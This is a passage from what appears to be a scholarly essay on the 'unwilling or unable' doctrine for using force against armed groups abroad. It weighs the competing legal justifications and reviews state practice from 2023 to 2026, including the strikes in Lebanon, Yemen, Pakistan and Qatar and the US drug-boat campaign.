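Other lawyers justify the force by the territorial state's own conduct. If that state is to blame for the attack, it has little ground to object to the response. Erika de Wet, according to Blum and Goldberg, suggests that unwillingness makes the group's attack attributable to the territorial state, though inability does not. Said Mahmoudi equates unwillingness with "substantial involvement", which makes it a kind of complicity. Tsagourias opposes treating that phrase as a rule of attribution but thinks it is broad enough to cover toleration. The negotiators of the Definition of Aggression chose it over "open and active participation", which would have excluded passive support.

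A looser version relies on due diligence. Jinks describes the idea behind it as forfeiture, meaning that a state that does not suppress attacks from its territory gives up some of the protection sovereignty normally provides.

Unlike necessity, these arguments explain why B loses its right to object. But attribution and complicity justify too much. If the attack is B's own, A may use force in self-defence against B's army, and states that strike armed groups usually insist that they are not targeting the host state's army. Iran accused Iraq of giving Kurdish groups training, money, intelligence and sanctuary. As Tsagourias notes, it still struck only the groups, and it did much the same in Syria in 2018, when it attacked a group that it said Saudi Arabia supported.

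A breach of due diligence, on the other hand, does not justify force. A state that breaks an international duty owes reparation, so A could demand money from B. The injured state may also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make the other state comply. These must be peaceful, so A could suspend a trade agreement with B but could not bomb it.

None of these arguments covers a government that fought the armed group and lost. Blum and Goldberg divide the duty of due diligence into notice, capacity and diligent action. B knew about the group and did all it could to stop it, but lacked the capacity to win, so it has not broken the duty. B also gave the group no help that could count as complicity, and it did not direct the shelling.

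Trapp has tried to narrow this gap. She argues that states have had less room to plead weakness since 2001, because the standards for fighting terrorism have become more specific and foreign help is available. On her view, a government that turns down money and training for its border troops would be partly responsible for its own inability. Her argument is reasonable where the neglect goes back years, although Blum and Goldberg report that no court has endorsed it. It does not apply to B, because the only help B refused was a foreign bombing campaign on its own soil, and accepting that is a lot to ask of a government as a "reasonable step".

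Ohlin (2022), in *Disentangling the Unwilling or Unable Standard for Foreign Intervention*, suggests that "unwilling" and "unable" rest on different theories. The case of B supports him. Blame may explain why a state that shelters an armed group loses some protection, but B has done nothing blameworthy.

### A right against any attacker, and an excuse towards the host

Tsagourias rejects both approaches. In his view, the test addresses the practical conditions for using force but does not explain how force in B can be lawful. He also argues that attribution confuses the law on using force with the law on responsibility for wrongs. In articles from 2016 and 2025, he separates A's relationship with the group from A's relationship with B.

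Tsagourias begins with force against the armed group. He argues that self-defence is a primary right that stands beside the ban on force, not an exception to it. Primary rules set out what states must or may do, while secondary rules deal with the consequences of a breach. He notes that the right is older than the ban and that the Charter's drafters placed it in Article 51, in the chapter on threats to the peace, well away from the ban in Article 2(4). He also points out that in the Nicaragua and Congo cases, the International Court of Justice first examined whether the conditions for self-defence were met and turned to other rules only after rejecting the claim. If self-defence were an exception, he says, the Court would have had to start with the ban.

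Tsagourias therefore treats an armed attack as a fact that does not depend on a breach of Article 2(4). The article's ban on force does not bind armed groups, so they cannot breach it, but they can still attack a state, and the state may defend itself. He thinks it would make no sense to treat self-defence as a punishment for breaching the ban, because a state could then never act against an imminent attack, before anyone has breached it.

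The evidence for this first step is mixed. A court may examine a defence first only because it could settle the case, and the Court described self-defence as an exception in the Nicaragua judgment. But Tsagourias needs only the weaker claim that the ban's limitation to states does not also apply to Article 51, and the wording of that article supports him.

A aims at the group, but its bombs fall on B's territory and breach B's sovereignty. Under Article 21 of the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, an act is not wrongful if it is a lawful measure of self-defence that conforms to the Charter. James Crawford, who guided the Articles to completion, gave examples of what this covers. A state defending itself may trespass on the aggressor's territory, interfere in its internal affairs or disrupt trade that a treaty protects. Tsagourias would treat A's incidental breach of B's sovereignty in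 the same way.

The obvious objection to relying on Article 21, which covers self-defence, is that the territorial state is not the aggressor. The International Law Commission left open how the article affects third states. Tsagourias answers that the Articles are general rules, so Article 21 should cover any incidental breach, whichever state suffers it. But Article 22 protects a countermeasure only in relation to the state it targets. The Articles evidently do not treat all such defences as valid against every state, so Tsagourias needs a further reason to treat self-defence that way.

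Blum and Goldberg object more simply that Article 21 adds nothing if the Charter permits the strike and cannot help if the Charter forbids it. This misses one possibility. A strike could be lawful with respect to the group and still breach a separate duty to B, and Tsagourias wants Article 21 to fill that gap.

His argument also works best if A has breached only B's sovereignty and not the ban on force. He observes that governments usually complain of a breach of their sovereignty, perhaps because the attacking state has no hostile intent towards them. The International Law Association does not accept that such force escapes Article 2(4). Article 26 denies these defences to a state that breaches a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot agree to set it aside. As a fallback, Tsagourias argues that only the ban on aggression clearly has this status, so Article 21 might still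 excuse a lesser breach of Article 2(4). Many lawyers disagree and regard the whole ban on force as peremptory.

Tsagourias writes that Article 21 *excuses* the state that acts in self-defence, which would mean that it wronged the territorial state but does not have to answer for it. Blum and Goldberg report that Federica Paddeu, who has written a book and several articles on the circumstances precluding wrongfulness, regards all of them as *justifications*. On that view, the state that acts in self-defence does the territorial state no wrong.

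Paddeu's description is closer to the text of Article 21, which removes the wrongfulness of the act and not just the responsibility for it. It is also harsher for B, because the strike B suffered would be lawful rather than an excusable wrong. B probably could not lawfully shoot at A's aircraft either, under the international lawyer Terry Gill's maxim, quoted by Tsagourias, that "there is no self-defence against self-defence".

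Both versions allow A to bomb the camp if the force is necessary and proportionate. B's good faith is irrelevant to Article 21. Strictly speaking, the unwilling-or-unable test is also irrelevant, except as evidence that A had no alternative.

### The plea of necessity

The Articles on State Responsibility also contain a separate plea of necessity, in Article 25. It is easily confused with the necessity condition of self-defence, which Bhaskaran calls "the doctrine of necessity". Under Article 25, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The state that suffers the breach need not have done anything wrong, so the plea looks well suited to a case like B's.

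Some lawyers have argued that necessity could justify such force. Roberto Ago, the International Law Commission's rapporteur, suggested in 1980 that it might cover a limited incursion to stop an armed group that was preparing an attack. Louise Arimatsu made a fuller case in 2013. She thinks Turkey's statements about its 1995 operation in Iraq sound more like necessity than self-defence, because Turkey did not accuse Iraq of wrongdoing.

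But Article 25 does not protect an act that seriously impairs an essential interest of the other state, and control of its own territory is surely such an interest. Tom Ruys, whom Blum and Goldberg also quote, adds that the Charter's rules on force exclude defences from outside the Charter. Arimatsu replies that lawyers should weigh the two states' interests against each other, but she would still require an extremely grave threat, and her example is Afghanistan after the attacks of 11 September. Shelling from one border valley would probably not be grave enough.

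### Blum and Goldberg's ship in a storm

Blum and Goldberg also rely on necessity, but they use private law to work out its terms. They assume, without trying to prove it, that some version of the doctrine, perhaps a narrow one, is plausible, and ask what the state using force would then owe the state on whose territory it acts. They compare a strike on another state's territory with a trespass on someone's land, and look for the closest parallel in Anglo-American law.

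They reject two examples. In the first, fire threatens a town, and anyone may burn down a house to create a firebreak without compensating the owner. But the owner belongs to the community that the firebreak saves, whereas A is mainly protecting itself. In the second, a bath overflows in an upstairs flat and the absent owner refuses to let the downstairs neighbour in. The neighbour may break down the door to turn off the tap without paying for the damage. But the flat's owner caused the flood, whereas B did not cause the shelling.

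The closest match is *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, which the Minnesota Supreme Court decided in 1910. A ship had finished unloading and was required to leave the dock when a fierce storm arose. The master kept the ship tied up, and the storm battered it against the dock, damaging the dock. The court thought the master had acted prudently, but it still made the shipowner pay for the damage because he had saved his own property by using someone else's. The philosopher Joel Feinberg has a similar example, in which a hiker survives a storm by breaking into a cabin and burning some of the furniture. Most people think the hiker may do this and should pay for the furniture afterwards.

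Under what lawyers call an "incomplete privilege", the owner may not throw the intruder out, but the intruder must pay for the damage. The owner loses some or all of this compensation if his own culpable conduct created the danger.

Blum and Goldberg apply the same rule to states. State A may enter state B to stop an imminent attack by a group there, but only with the force that the danger requires. If B was unable to stop the group, A owes it compensation for harm to people and property that were not legitimate targets. A may also owe something for violating B's sovereignty, at least as a matter of fairness. If B was unwilling to stop the group, it forfeits the claim or receives less.

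They interpret "unwilling" narrowly. A government that holds back because it must contain unrest at home may have breached its duty of due diligence but still keep its claim to compensation. They also reject the argument, associated with Franklin Berman, that a weak government becomes unwilling by refusing foreign forces, since it may fear that the group will turn on it. On this approach, B does not lose its claim to compensation by refusing A's aircraft.

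The analogy is weakest when force kills people. The shipowner damaged a dock. As Blum and Goldberg point out, American law does allow someone acting out of private necessity to use reasonable force against the owner or even a third person, but bombs that kill three villagers go far beyond that. A court also decided what the shipowner had been entitled to do, while A decides for itself. Blum and Goldberg treat this as a reason to require payment, because a state will judge its own case generously and the law should make acting on that judgement more expensive. The argument is sensible but limited, since a bridge in a poor country may cost less than the bombs that destroyed it, and a rich state might come to regard compensation as a fee for permission to use force.

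### What the weak government is owed

| Justification | May A bomb the camp? | What A owes B |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity within self-defence | Yes | Nothing |
| B's own failure | No, because B did not fail in any duty | Full reparation for an unlawful strike |
| Right against any attacker, with Article 21 | Yes | No reparation; payment for material loss is an open question |
| Plea of necessity | Probably not; the threat is too small | Full reparation if the plea fails; payment for material loss is an open question if it succeeds |
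| Private-law analogy | Yes, if another attack is imminent | Compensation for the villagers and the bridge, and perhaps for the entry itself |

Most international lawyers assume that a state owes no compensation for a lawful strike. Mathias Forteau, for example, writes that without a wrongful act a state automatically bears no responsibility, and so has no duty to make reparation. Blum and Goldberg answer that a state can have a duty to pay even when it has done nothing wrong. Treaties already require states to pay for damage from space objects, even if the launch was lawful.

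They also rely on Article 27 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which provides that invoking one of the listed defences does not prejudice "the question of compensation for any material loss". This wording leaves open whether compensation is owed. Robert Kolb takes it to mean that B may ask for compensation but has no right to receive it.

Two cases support B a little. In a dispute over a dam project on the Danube, Hungary accepted that a plea of necessity would not free it from compensating its partner, Czechoslovakia. In 2005 the arbitrators in *CMS v. Argentina* said that necessity "does not exclude the duty to compensate" the owner of the rights that a state sacrifices. The plea failed on the facts in both disputes, so neither decision ordered payment for a lawful act. Neither case was about military force.

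A might deny that Article 27 applies, because if its strike was lawful from the start, as supporters of the necessity argument believe, there was no breach to justify. Blum and Goldberg acknowledge that their position is new in international law, but it gives the fairest result in the table. A does not have to endure the shelling, and B, which is equally innocent, does not have to bear the cost of A's safety. The result depends on Blum and Goldberg's assumption that A may enter B at all.

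### Does the test rank states by their fitness to govern?

On three of the five arguments, B lost its protection because it was poor and badly armed. Critics from the global South compare this to the nineteenth century, when European lawyers applied a "standard of civilisation" to decide which countries were full members of international society. According to *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept*, nobody codified the criteria. In practice they were the forms of government common in Europe at the time, and they helped to justify colonialism. The term fell out of use after 1945, when self-determination opened membership to nearly all peoples.

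Ntina Tzouvala argues in *TWAIL and the “Unwilling or Unable” Doctrine* (2017, first published online in 2016) that the unwilling-or-unable doctrine closely replicates this standard. TWAIL stands for Third World Approaches to International Law, a school of scholars who study how the law has served powerful states and how it might serve others. Under the doctrine, a state keeps the full protection of its borders only as long as others consider it capable of governing what happens inside them.

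The judgement also has effects before anyone uses force. In Opinio Juris' *AJIL Unbound Symposium on Third World Approaches to International Law* (2016), Tzouvala writes that weaker states come under pressure to adopt policies that powerful states like, to avoid being "branded" unwilling or unable. She compares this with the reforms that non-Western countries once had to introduce to qualify as civilised.

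Tzouvala (2023), in *The "Unwilling or Unable" Doctrine and the Political Economy of the War*, calls the result a "gradated form of sovereignty". She also argues that the doctrine helps to secure lasting demand for military services and equipment, but her point about sovereignty does not depend on this economic claim. Gurmendi Dunkelberg (2024), in *‘Bombable geographies’ and the international Monroe*, reaches a similar view through history. He regards the test as an imperial logic that surfaces in some periods and disappears in others, rather than as an old principle or an invention of the war on terror. President Buchanan's proposal for an American protectorate in northern Mexico gives this view some support.

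The standard is also difficult to argue against without accepting it. *Capitalism as Civilization Book Review* (Alvarez, 2023) explains the claim in Tzouvala's book that even the non-Western lawyers most intent on resisting the standard reproduce it. Syria's 2015 reply to Australia is an example. Syria pointed to its army's long fight against ISIS, which was a good answer to the accusation but also a defense of its record as a government.

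The objection damages some justifications more than others. It is very strong against the idea that a state forfeits its sovereignty by failing to control its territory, because that idea openly divides states into those that deserve protection and those that do not. It is weaker against the necessity argument, which depends only on whether anyone else will stop a particular attack. A rich state that sheltered an armed group would fail the same test, though nobody is likely to bomb it. Blum and Goldberg expect most strikes to involve a strong, wealthy state acting in a weak, poor one, and they see this as a reason for generous compensation.

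Supporters reply that weak states are victims too. Colombia, Iran and Kenya have all used force against groups across a border, and Kenya invoked self-defence when it entered Somalia in 2011. The African Union's 2005 pact on non-aggression lists armed force by non-state actors among acts of aggression, as Tsagourias notes, and also covers harbouring terrorists. The pact shows that African governments worry about such attacks, but not that they accept the doctrine. In their common position of 2024, they insisted on attribution to a state.

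A victim state too weak to strike back can ask an ally for help, as Iraq did in 2014, but an ally that sends aircraft may also bring its own priorities. Bhaskaran is suspicious of this whole line of defence and rejects as a fallacy the idea that the "vulnerable" victim state always needs protection.

In her essay, Tzouvala also observes that resistance to the doctrine has been widespread, and concludes that the law on force changed profoundly after 1945 as sovereignty spread beyond the West. In the nineteenth century, governments outside Europe often had to meet the standard of civilisation or suffer the consequences. Mexico and the African Union can now reject the unwilling-or-unable test, and their rejection counts as evidence of what the law is.

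The test could even protect a weak territorial state. Jinks describes one reading in which it balances the sovereignty of both states by giving the territorial state the first chance to deal with the armed group. The territorial state would be better off under that rule than under one that let the attacked state strike wherever an attack came from. But it gets that chance only if the attacked state asks it to act, and the governments that struck in Ecuador, Pakistan and Syria did not ask.

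## Claims made against Hezbollah, the Houthis, cross-border militants and drug cartels, 2023 to 2026

Since October 2023 governments have struck armed groups in Lebanon, Yemen, Iran, Pakistan, Qatar and Afghanistan, and the United States has killed suspected drug traffickers at sea and a gang leader in Venezuela. Most of these governments said they were defending themselves, but hardly any said that the territorial state was unwilling or unable to act. Whether a strike counts as practice for or against the doctrine therefore depends on what the government claimed.

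### Hezbollah in Lebanon

Hezbollah began firing at Israeli positions on 8 October 2023, the day after Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza. Israel immediately wrote to the UN, reporting 45 mortar shells and saying it held the Lebanese government responsible for any attack from Lebanese territory. It said it expected the Lebanese army to prevent such attacks, as Security Council resolutions required, and reserved the right to take further measures. *Israël-Liban* (Bensouda, 2025) collects this letter and other governments' statements up to the ceasefire of 26 November 2024.

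The demand that Lebanon's army act is close to the request Deeks wanted victim states to make. But in the letters and speeches that Bensouda quotes, Israel called Lebanon *responsible*, which is a bigger accusation, and never went on to call it unwilling or unable. Taken literally, the accusation makes a government answerable for every rocket fired from its soil, whatever it knew or tried to do. The judges in the Corfu Channel case refused to infer responsibility from control of territory alone. In August 2024 Israel blamed the Lebanese state alongside Hezbollah for the fighting. A week later, according to the Lebanese news site This Is Beirut, Israel accused Lebanon of failing to disarm Hezbollah and control the southern border.

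Lebanon denied that Israel had any right to defend itself on Lebanese territory, and did not argue about what the Lebanese army could have done. After Israeli troops crossed the border on 1 October 2024, Lebanon invoked Article 2(4). Two weeks later it dismissed Israel's allegations, particularly the claim of self-defence, as entirely unfounded.

Other governments divided roughly as they had in 2006. The United States repeatedly affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, and pointed out in July 2024 that the rocket that killed twelve children in Majdal Shams came from an area Hezbollah controlled. Britain also supported Israel's right to protect its citizens. Russia, Algeria and the Arab states at the UN condemned Israeli aggression. France condemned Hezbollah's attacks but said the ground incursions violated Lebanese sovereignty, and Slovenia had warned beforehand that extending the war across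 the border would be an attack on a sovereign state. Ecuador, which Colombia bombed in 2008, recognised the right of self-defence under Article 51 and in the same statement required respect for Lebanon's territorial integrity. Ecuador came close to answering Egan's two questions separately, but did not explain how a state could exercise the right while respecting the border.

The ceasefire agreement left Israel and Lebanon their inherent right of self-defence, "consistent with international law". Israel kept striking what it said were Hezbollah targets. The self-defence clause only preserves whatever right Israel already had, so it does not amount to Lebanese consent to the strikes.

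In August 2025 Lebanon's cabinet told the army to plan Hezbollah's disarmament, and in January 2026 the army announced that it had finished the first phase, south of the Litani river. Netanyahu's office called this an encouraging beginning but far from sufficient. Heavy fighting resumed in March 2026 after Hezbollah fired on Israel in support of Iran, and the Lebanese government responded by banning the group's military activities. By then Lebanon was plainly willing, and the dispute was over a question lawyers had left unanswered in 2012: how much a weak army must achieve, and how fast, before a neighbouring state may use force itself.

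### Hamas leaders in Doha

On 9 September 2025 Israeli aircraft bombed a building in Doha, Qatar, where Hamas leaders were discussing an American ceasefire proposal. The strike killed a Qatari security officer and five people linked to Hamas, but the senior leaders survived.

Qatar could not be called unable, since it controls all of its small territory. It had hosted Hamas's political office since 2012 at the request of the United States. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu accepted full responsibility for the strike and linked it to the attack of 7 October 2023 and to a shooting in Jerusalem the day before. On 10 September he told Qatar, and any other state that harbours terrorists, to expel them or put them on trial, or Israel would act. He compared this with the American pursuit of al-Qaeda after 2001.

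Israel's claim against Qatar resembled the harbouring claim of 2001 more than the unwilling-or-unable test, and Israel issued its ultimatum a day after the bombing. The case also shows how loosely "unwilling" can be applied. Before the strike, Stahn (2025) warned in *Save in the Common Interest* that a victim state can call a host unwilling merely because the host deals with a group by non-military means. Qatar was mediating between Israel and Hamas when Israel attacked.

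Two days later all fifteen members of the Security Council, including the United States, condemned the strike in a joint press statement that supported Qatar's sovereignty but did not name Israel. On 29 September Netanyahu called Qatar's prime minister from Washington. According to the American account, he expressed regret that Israel had violated Qatari sovereignty and promised not to do it again.

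States seldom concede so much. The concession is good evidence against a right to strike a group's leaders wherever they are, but weaker evidence about the unwilling-or-unable test. Hamas had not attacked Israel from Qatar, so many versions of the doctrine would have excluded the strike anyway. Qatar also hosts a large American air base, which gave the United States its own reasons to press for an apology.

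### The Houthis and the Red Sea

The Houthis, a Yemeni movement supported by Iran, have held the capital, Sanaa, since 2014 and control much of the Red Sea coast. In November 2023 they began attacking merchant ships, saying they were acting in support of the Palestinians. The United States and Britain started bombing Houthi sites in Yemen on the night of 11 January 2024.

Stahn writes that the American and British justification inherently relied on the logic of the unwilling-or-unable doctrine, because Yemen's government had not consented to the strikes. This is an inference about what the argument requires. Britain published a summary of its legal position on 12 January, in which it cited attacks on shipping, including on a British warship, and argued that force was the only feasible way to deal with them. It did not discuss the Yemeni government, nor had it discussed the Syrian government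 in its letters of 2014 and 2015.

The omission is odd, because the doctrine would have suited the facts well. Yemen's recognised government, based in Aden, had no control over the launch sites. It did not protest against the strikes, and it blamed the Houthis for dragging the country into a military confrontation. Germany's narrower argument about ISIS, based on a government's loss of territory, would have fitted equally well. The Aden government's reaction could also be read as tacit consent, although it came after the first strikes.

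Lawyers argued about who had suffered an armed attack. Stahn notes that the merchant ships the Houthis attacked sailed under the flags of Panama, the Bahamas, Liberia, Singapore and the Marshall Islands. The United States maintained that states have long had a right to defend merchant vessels. Russia objected that this would let intervening states use force as they pleased, and Stahn agrees that self-defence includes no general right to protect "international commercial shipping". But the Houthis had also fired at American and British warships, which a state may certainly defend. Whether it may also bomb the launch sites on land depends on necessity and on the position of the territorial state, Yemen.

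In Resolution 2722, the Security Council "took note" of states' right, in accordance with international law, to defend their vessels, but it avoided the question of bombing Yemen. As with Resolution 2249 on ISIS, the wording suited both sides of the legal debate. Stahn describes the resolution as an after-the-fact reaction, but the Council adopted it on 10 January 2024, a day before the strikes began.

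The United States opened a larger campaign in March 2025. *Letter to Congressional Leaders on United States Military Operations in Yemen* (Trump, 2025) described the Houthis as a "band of pirates" operating from bases in Yemen, and presented the strikes as a defence of American forces and of freedom of navigation. This argument started from the Houthis' actions at sea, whereas the United States had based its 2014 argument on what Syria was failing to do on its own territory.

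### Strikes between Iran, Pakistan, India and Afghanistan

Four neighbours in Asia made similar complaints about one another in these years, and Pakistan was on both sides of the argument.

On 16 January 2024 Iran fired missiles and drones at what it said were bases of Jaish al-Adl, a Baluch militant group, in south-western Pakistan. The group had killed eleven Iranian police officers a month earlier. Iran's foreign minister said the targets were Iranian terrorists and that Iran respected Pakistan's sovereignty. Pakistan said the strike was illegal and had killed two children. It complained in particular that Iran had attacked despite several channels of communication between the two governments, implying that Iran should have asked first.

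Two days later Pakistan bombed Baluch separatists in Iran. It said publicly that it had given Iran dossiers of evidence about the militants' sanctuaries in "ungoverned spaces" inside Iran, that Iran had not acted on them, and that Pakistan had credible intelligence of large attacks to come. These claims cover several of Deeks's factors, including past requests, lack of control and an urgent threat, without using the phrase "unwilling or unable". Iran protested and said that the victims were foreign women, children and men. The ambassadors were back at their posts within ten days.

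The exchange is difficult to use as evidence of customary law because each government claimed the right to strike and denied it to the other at almost the same time. Their quick reconciliation suggests that neither wanted a legal ruling on who had been right. When Pakistan was the country under attack, India's foreign ministry said that it understood "actions that countries take in their self defence".

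On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. On 7 May, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said that Pakistan had taken no demonstrable step against the "terrorist infrastructure" on its territory in the two weeks since the Pahalgam attack, and that intelligence pointed to further attacks. He said India had therefore used its right "to respond and pre-empt". Misri did not say "unwilling or unable" or cite Article 51.

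India's statement describes an unwilling state without using the term. It fits two of the three conditions that India had listed at the 2021 Arria-formula meeting, repeated attacks and an unwilling host. For the third, active support by the host, India relied on its long-standing accusation that Pakistan sponsors the groups. If that is true, Pakistan is the attacker and India does not need the doctrine. Pakistan denied any part in the massacre and offered to cooperate with a neutral investigation. India rejected the offer, so the dispute over whether Pakistan was unwilling depended on whether the offer was credible.

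Pakistan answered with strikes of its own before a ceasefire on 10 May. Its Permanent Mission to the UN called India's operation unprovoked aggression and Pakistan's response self-defence in *Lettre datée du 16 mai 2025* (2025). Pakistan had the simpler legal case because it was claiming to defend itself against a state. A commentary on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, reports that international observers found Pakistan's response proportionate, and that critics faulted India for acting alone and publishing no intelligence that others could verify. But the commentary's heading for Pakistan's operation is "A Wall Without the Brick of Self-Defence". Among governments, Israel supported India's right to self-defence, China called the Indian operation regrettable, and most others asked both countries to show restraint.

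Pakistan has repeatedly bombed Afghanistan to hit the Pakistani Taliban, an armed group fighting the Pakistani state. Explosions in Kabul on 9 October 2025, which the Afghan authorities blamed on Pakistani aircraft, led to a week of border fighting and a ceasefire brokered by Qatar and Turkey. In February 2026 Pakistan struck what it called seven militant camps. It said it had repeatedly urged the Afghan Taliban to take verifiable measures against the militants, but they had taken no substantive action. Within a week the two sides were fighting openly, and Pakistan was bombing Kabul and Kandahar.

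The Afghan Taliban deny letting anyone attack Pakistan from Afghanistan, and they called Pakistan's strikes a violation of Afghan sovereignty. India, which had defended its own strikes in Pakistan on very similar grounds nine months earlier, also condemned Pakistan's strikes. The United States supported Pakistan's right to defend itself.

Pakistan's claim is about as close to the unwilling-or-unable doctrine as any made in this period. But once Pakistan began attacking the Afghan Taliban's own forces, it needed a different argument, as the United States did when it fought the Taliban in 2001.

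### Can drug trafficking be an armed attack?

Hezbollah, the Houthis and the Pakistani Taliban all use military weapons for political ends. In 2023 American politicians began to propose using military force against Mexican drug cartels as well. Horton (2024) recounts in *Bomb Thy Neighbor* that two congressmen drafted an authorisation for force against nine cartels, copying the wording of the 2001 authorisation against al-Qaeda, and that three Republican presidential candidates suggested or promised military action inside Mexico. Mexico's government objected repeatedly.

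The argument for using force against the drug cartels rests on the number of deaths, which matters if lawyers identify an armed attack by its scale and effects. More than a million Americans have died of drug overdoses since 1999, which Horton calculates is over 111 times the number killed and injured on 11 September 2001. Most of the recent deaths involve synthetic opioids such as fentanyl, and most of the fentanyl comes from cartels in Mexico.

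Horton nevertheless concludes that the cartels have not carried out an armed attack, and that bombing them in Mexico without its approval would very likely be illegal. Saul (2026), in *Human rights situation in extraterritorial security operations*, a submission to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights by the UN's special rapporteur on counter-terrorism, gives three reasons for the same conclusion:

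1. The groups do not use military-grade violence against the United States. Smuggling drugs that later kill the people who take them is not comparable to a military attack.
2. Their conduct does not reach the gravity of an attack by regular forces.
3. Even if it did, a state would have to have sent the group, because self-defence does not extend to attacks that private groups launch on their own.

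The third reason is the restrictive reading of Article 51, which the nine states that favored an expansive reading rejected at the 2021 meeting. Saul presents the restrictive reading as long-established law, which overstates the agreement among states. But someone who believes that ISIS could commit an armed attack by itself can still accept the first two reasons. The first is enough to decide the matter, because something that involves no force is not an armed attack, even if many people die of it.

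Smuggled drugs also kill people only after dealers have sold them and users have taken them. In discussing imminence in human rights law, Saul finds such deaths too remote to justify killing the smuggler, and his point applies equally well to self-defence. The cartels buy many of their guns in the United States, so without some limit of this kind the same argument would let Mexico bomb gun shops in Texas, which nobody thinks it may do.

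Cartels are very violent, and some own drones and armoured vehicles. But according to an analysis on Just Security, a cartel's activities must have a transborder element to qualify as an armed attack. Massacres inside Mexico are therefore no basis for American self-defence. A sustained cartel bombardment of an American border town might be, and then Mexico's ability to stop it would matter. Calling the cartels terrorists does not create a right of self-defence either. Chatham House's *Attacks on ‘drug boats’ are pushing the US away from the consensus* (2025) points out that a label does not make it lawful to kill people abroad, and that a state claiming self-defence must show that its opponent is about to launch something like a military assault.

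Horton also warns that the concept of armed attack must adapt or risk irrelevance. He has a point about politics, since governments will not ignore a threat that kills tens of thousands of people a year. But a definition wide enough to include the drug trade would also include much other harmful commerce, and Article 2(4) would then prohibit very little.

### Boats on the high seas

On 2 September 2025 American forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean that the United States said was carrying drugs for a designated terrorist organisation. American law requires the president to report such actions to Congress within 48 hours. Trump claimed self-defence in the White House's *Letter Informing Congress of Action Taken Consistent with the War Powers Resolution* (2025) and cited the "inability or unwillingness of some states in the region" to deal with threats from their territories.

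In his letter, Trump applied the unwilling-or-unable formula to a boat outside any state's territorial sea, where no territorial state's failure to act could matter. He did not name the states that had failed, and in the same letter he praised friendly countries for their significant efforts against the cartels.

The failure of other governments could at most help to show that force at sea was necessary, but that argument also fails because the United States could have stopped the boats itself. Saul cites the American secretary of state as indicating that the navy could have intercepted vessels but chose to destroy them to deter other traffickers.

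The U.S. government soon dropped the unwilling-or-unable formula. In a notice to Congress about a second strike, carried out on 15 September, the U.S. government (2025) said that the president had determined that the cartels' actions "constitute an armed attack against the United States". It cited the "cumulative effects" of hostile acts against the United States and friendly nations, and concluded that the country was in a non-international armed conflict with the cartels, meaning a war between a state and an armed group. The notice described the other states of the region only as victims.

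This claim is much broader because a state in an armed conflict may kill enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, so the United States would not have to justify each strike separately. Legally, an armed conflict with a group exists only if the group is organised like a fighting force and the violence between the two sides is intense. Saul finds that neither condition is met. The cartels have not been fighting the American military, and he denies that one side can create an armed conflict with a "turkey shoot" against suspected criminals.

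Saul accepts that Article 2(4) does not apply to force against a boat without a flag, because no state is wronged. Human rights law still protects the people on board, permitting lethal force only against an imminent threat to life. The law of the sea also protects them. A crew trying to stop a boat must first signal, then fire across its bows, and may use force against it only as a last resort.

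The United States justified using force against the Houthis by arguing that attacks on merchant ships can trigger self-defence. If so, Saul observes, a US strike that blew up a foreign-flagged vessel would be at least a prohibited use of force against the state where it is registered, and possibly an armed attack on that state.

By March 2026, Saul had counted an estimated 45 vessels attacked and at least 151 people killed. *Killing “narco-terrorists” at sea* (Saul 2026), published in September, puts the toll after one year at 68 vessels and at least 223 dead, and describes the attacks as serial extrajudicial killings that may be crimes against humanity. In a joint statement, *United States*, eight UN experts (Saul, Tidball-Binz and colleagues 2026) also denied that the cartels were carrying out armed attacks, and urged other governments to stop sharing intelligence that could help the strikes.

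The United States apparently did not tell the Security Council what it told Congress. *Report 20250904A*, an entry in the Reiss Center on Law and Security's database of presidential letters to Congress, records no Article 51 report for the first strike. In 2014 the United States had at least made its argument to the governments it hoped to persuade. A claim made only to a domestic legislature is still evidence of what a state believes, but it gives other states less reason to reply, so their silence is weaker evidence that they accept the claim.

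### A gang leader in Venezuela, and who agreed to the strike

The campaign extended to land in January 2026, when American forces attacked Venezuela, seized President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York to stand trial on drug and weapons charges. The United States called this a law enforcement operation. Saul calls it aggression, and notes that no exception to the ban on force covers "narco-terrorism". The United States had also accused Maduro of heading a cartel himself, which does not fit a doctrine about states that fail to control armed groups.

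Vice-President Delcy Rodríguez replaced Maduro. According to *Aftermath of US intervention*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency, most of the old system of government stayed in place, but Rodríguez cooperated closely with the United States, and the two countries restored diplomatic relations on 5 March.

In June an American strike killed Héctor Guerrero Flores, known as Niño Guerrero, the leader of the Tren de Aragua gang, at a compound in southern Venezuela. The evidence that Venezuela agreed to the strike is strong. Dawn's *US-Venezuela joint operation kills leader of Tren de Aragua gang* (2026) describes a joint operation. *US strike kills leader of Venezuela’s Tren de Aragua gang* (Martinez and Ward, 2026) quotes the Venezuelan information ministry as saying that Guerrero died in clashes with criminal groups during the operation. The American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth,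 wrote in a post reproduced by The Daily Wire that the United States had acted "in full collaboration with Venezuelan security forces". The Atlantic Council's *The recent US-Venezuelan strike on Tren de Aragua’s leader will reverberate* reports that the opposition leader María Corina Machado also supported the strike.

If the consent was valid, the United States needed neither self-defence nor the unwilling-or-unable doctrine. Its validity is open to doubt because a state must give consent freely, and The Philadelphia Inquirer describes Rodríguez as a "more pliant" replacement whom the United States helped to install after capturing her predecessor. A government that owes its position to an invasion five months earlier is not well placed to refuse. But nobody has shown that the United States threatened it over this strike, and Rodríguez had her own reasons to want the gang gone.

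Crootof (2026) argues in *Consent is Not Enough for U.S. Military Activities in Latin America* that a state cannot consent to force that it could not lawfully use itself. Venezuelan police may not bomb a suspect's house when they could arrest him, so Venezuela cannot permit American aircraft to do it. Trump called the strike "retribution" for the gang's American victims, but retribution is not a lawful purpose for either government.

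Mexico and Colombia have not consented to the use of force on their territory. Saul records that Trump has said several times since 2025 that he would consider using force against cartels there, and that the presidents of both countries protested. Saul regards these statements as unlawful threats in themselves. A strike in Mexico would fully revive the doctrine, against the government that had argued most persistently, in its 2025 paper and earlier, that no such rule exists. The United States would struggle to call Mexico unwilling, because in February 2026 Mexican soldiers killed the leader of the Jalisco cartel, the country's most wanted man, in an operation supported by US intelligence.

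### What became of the formula

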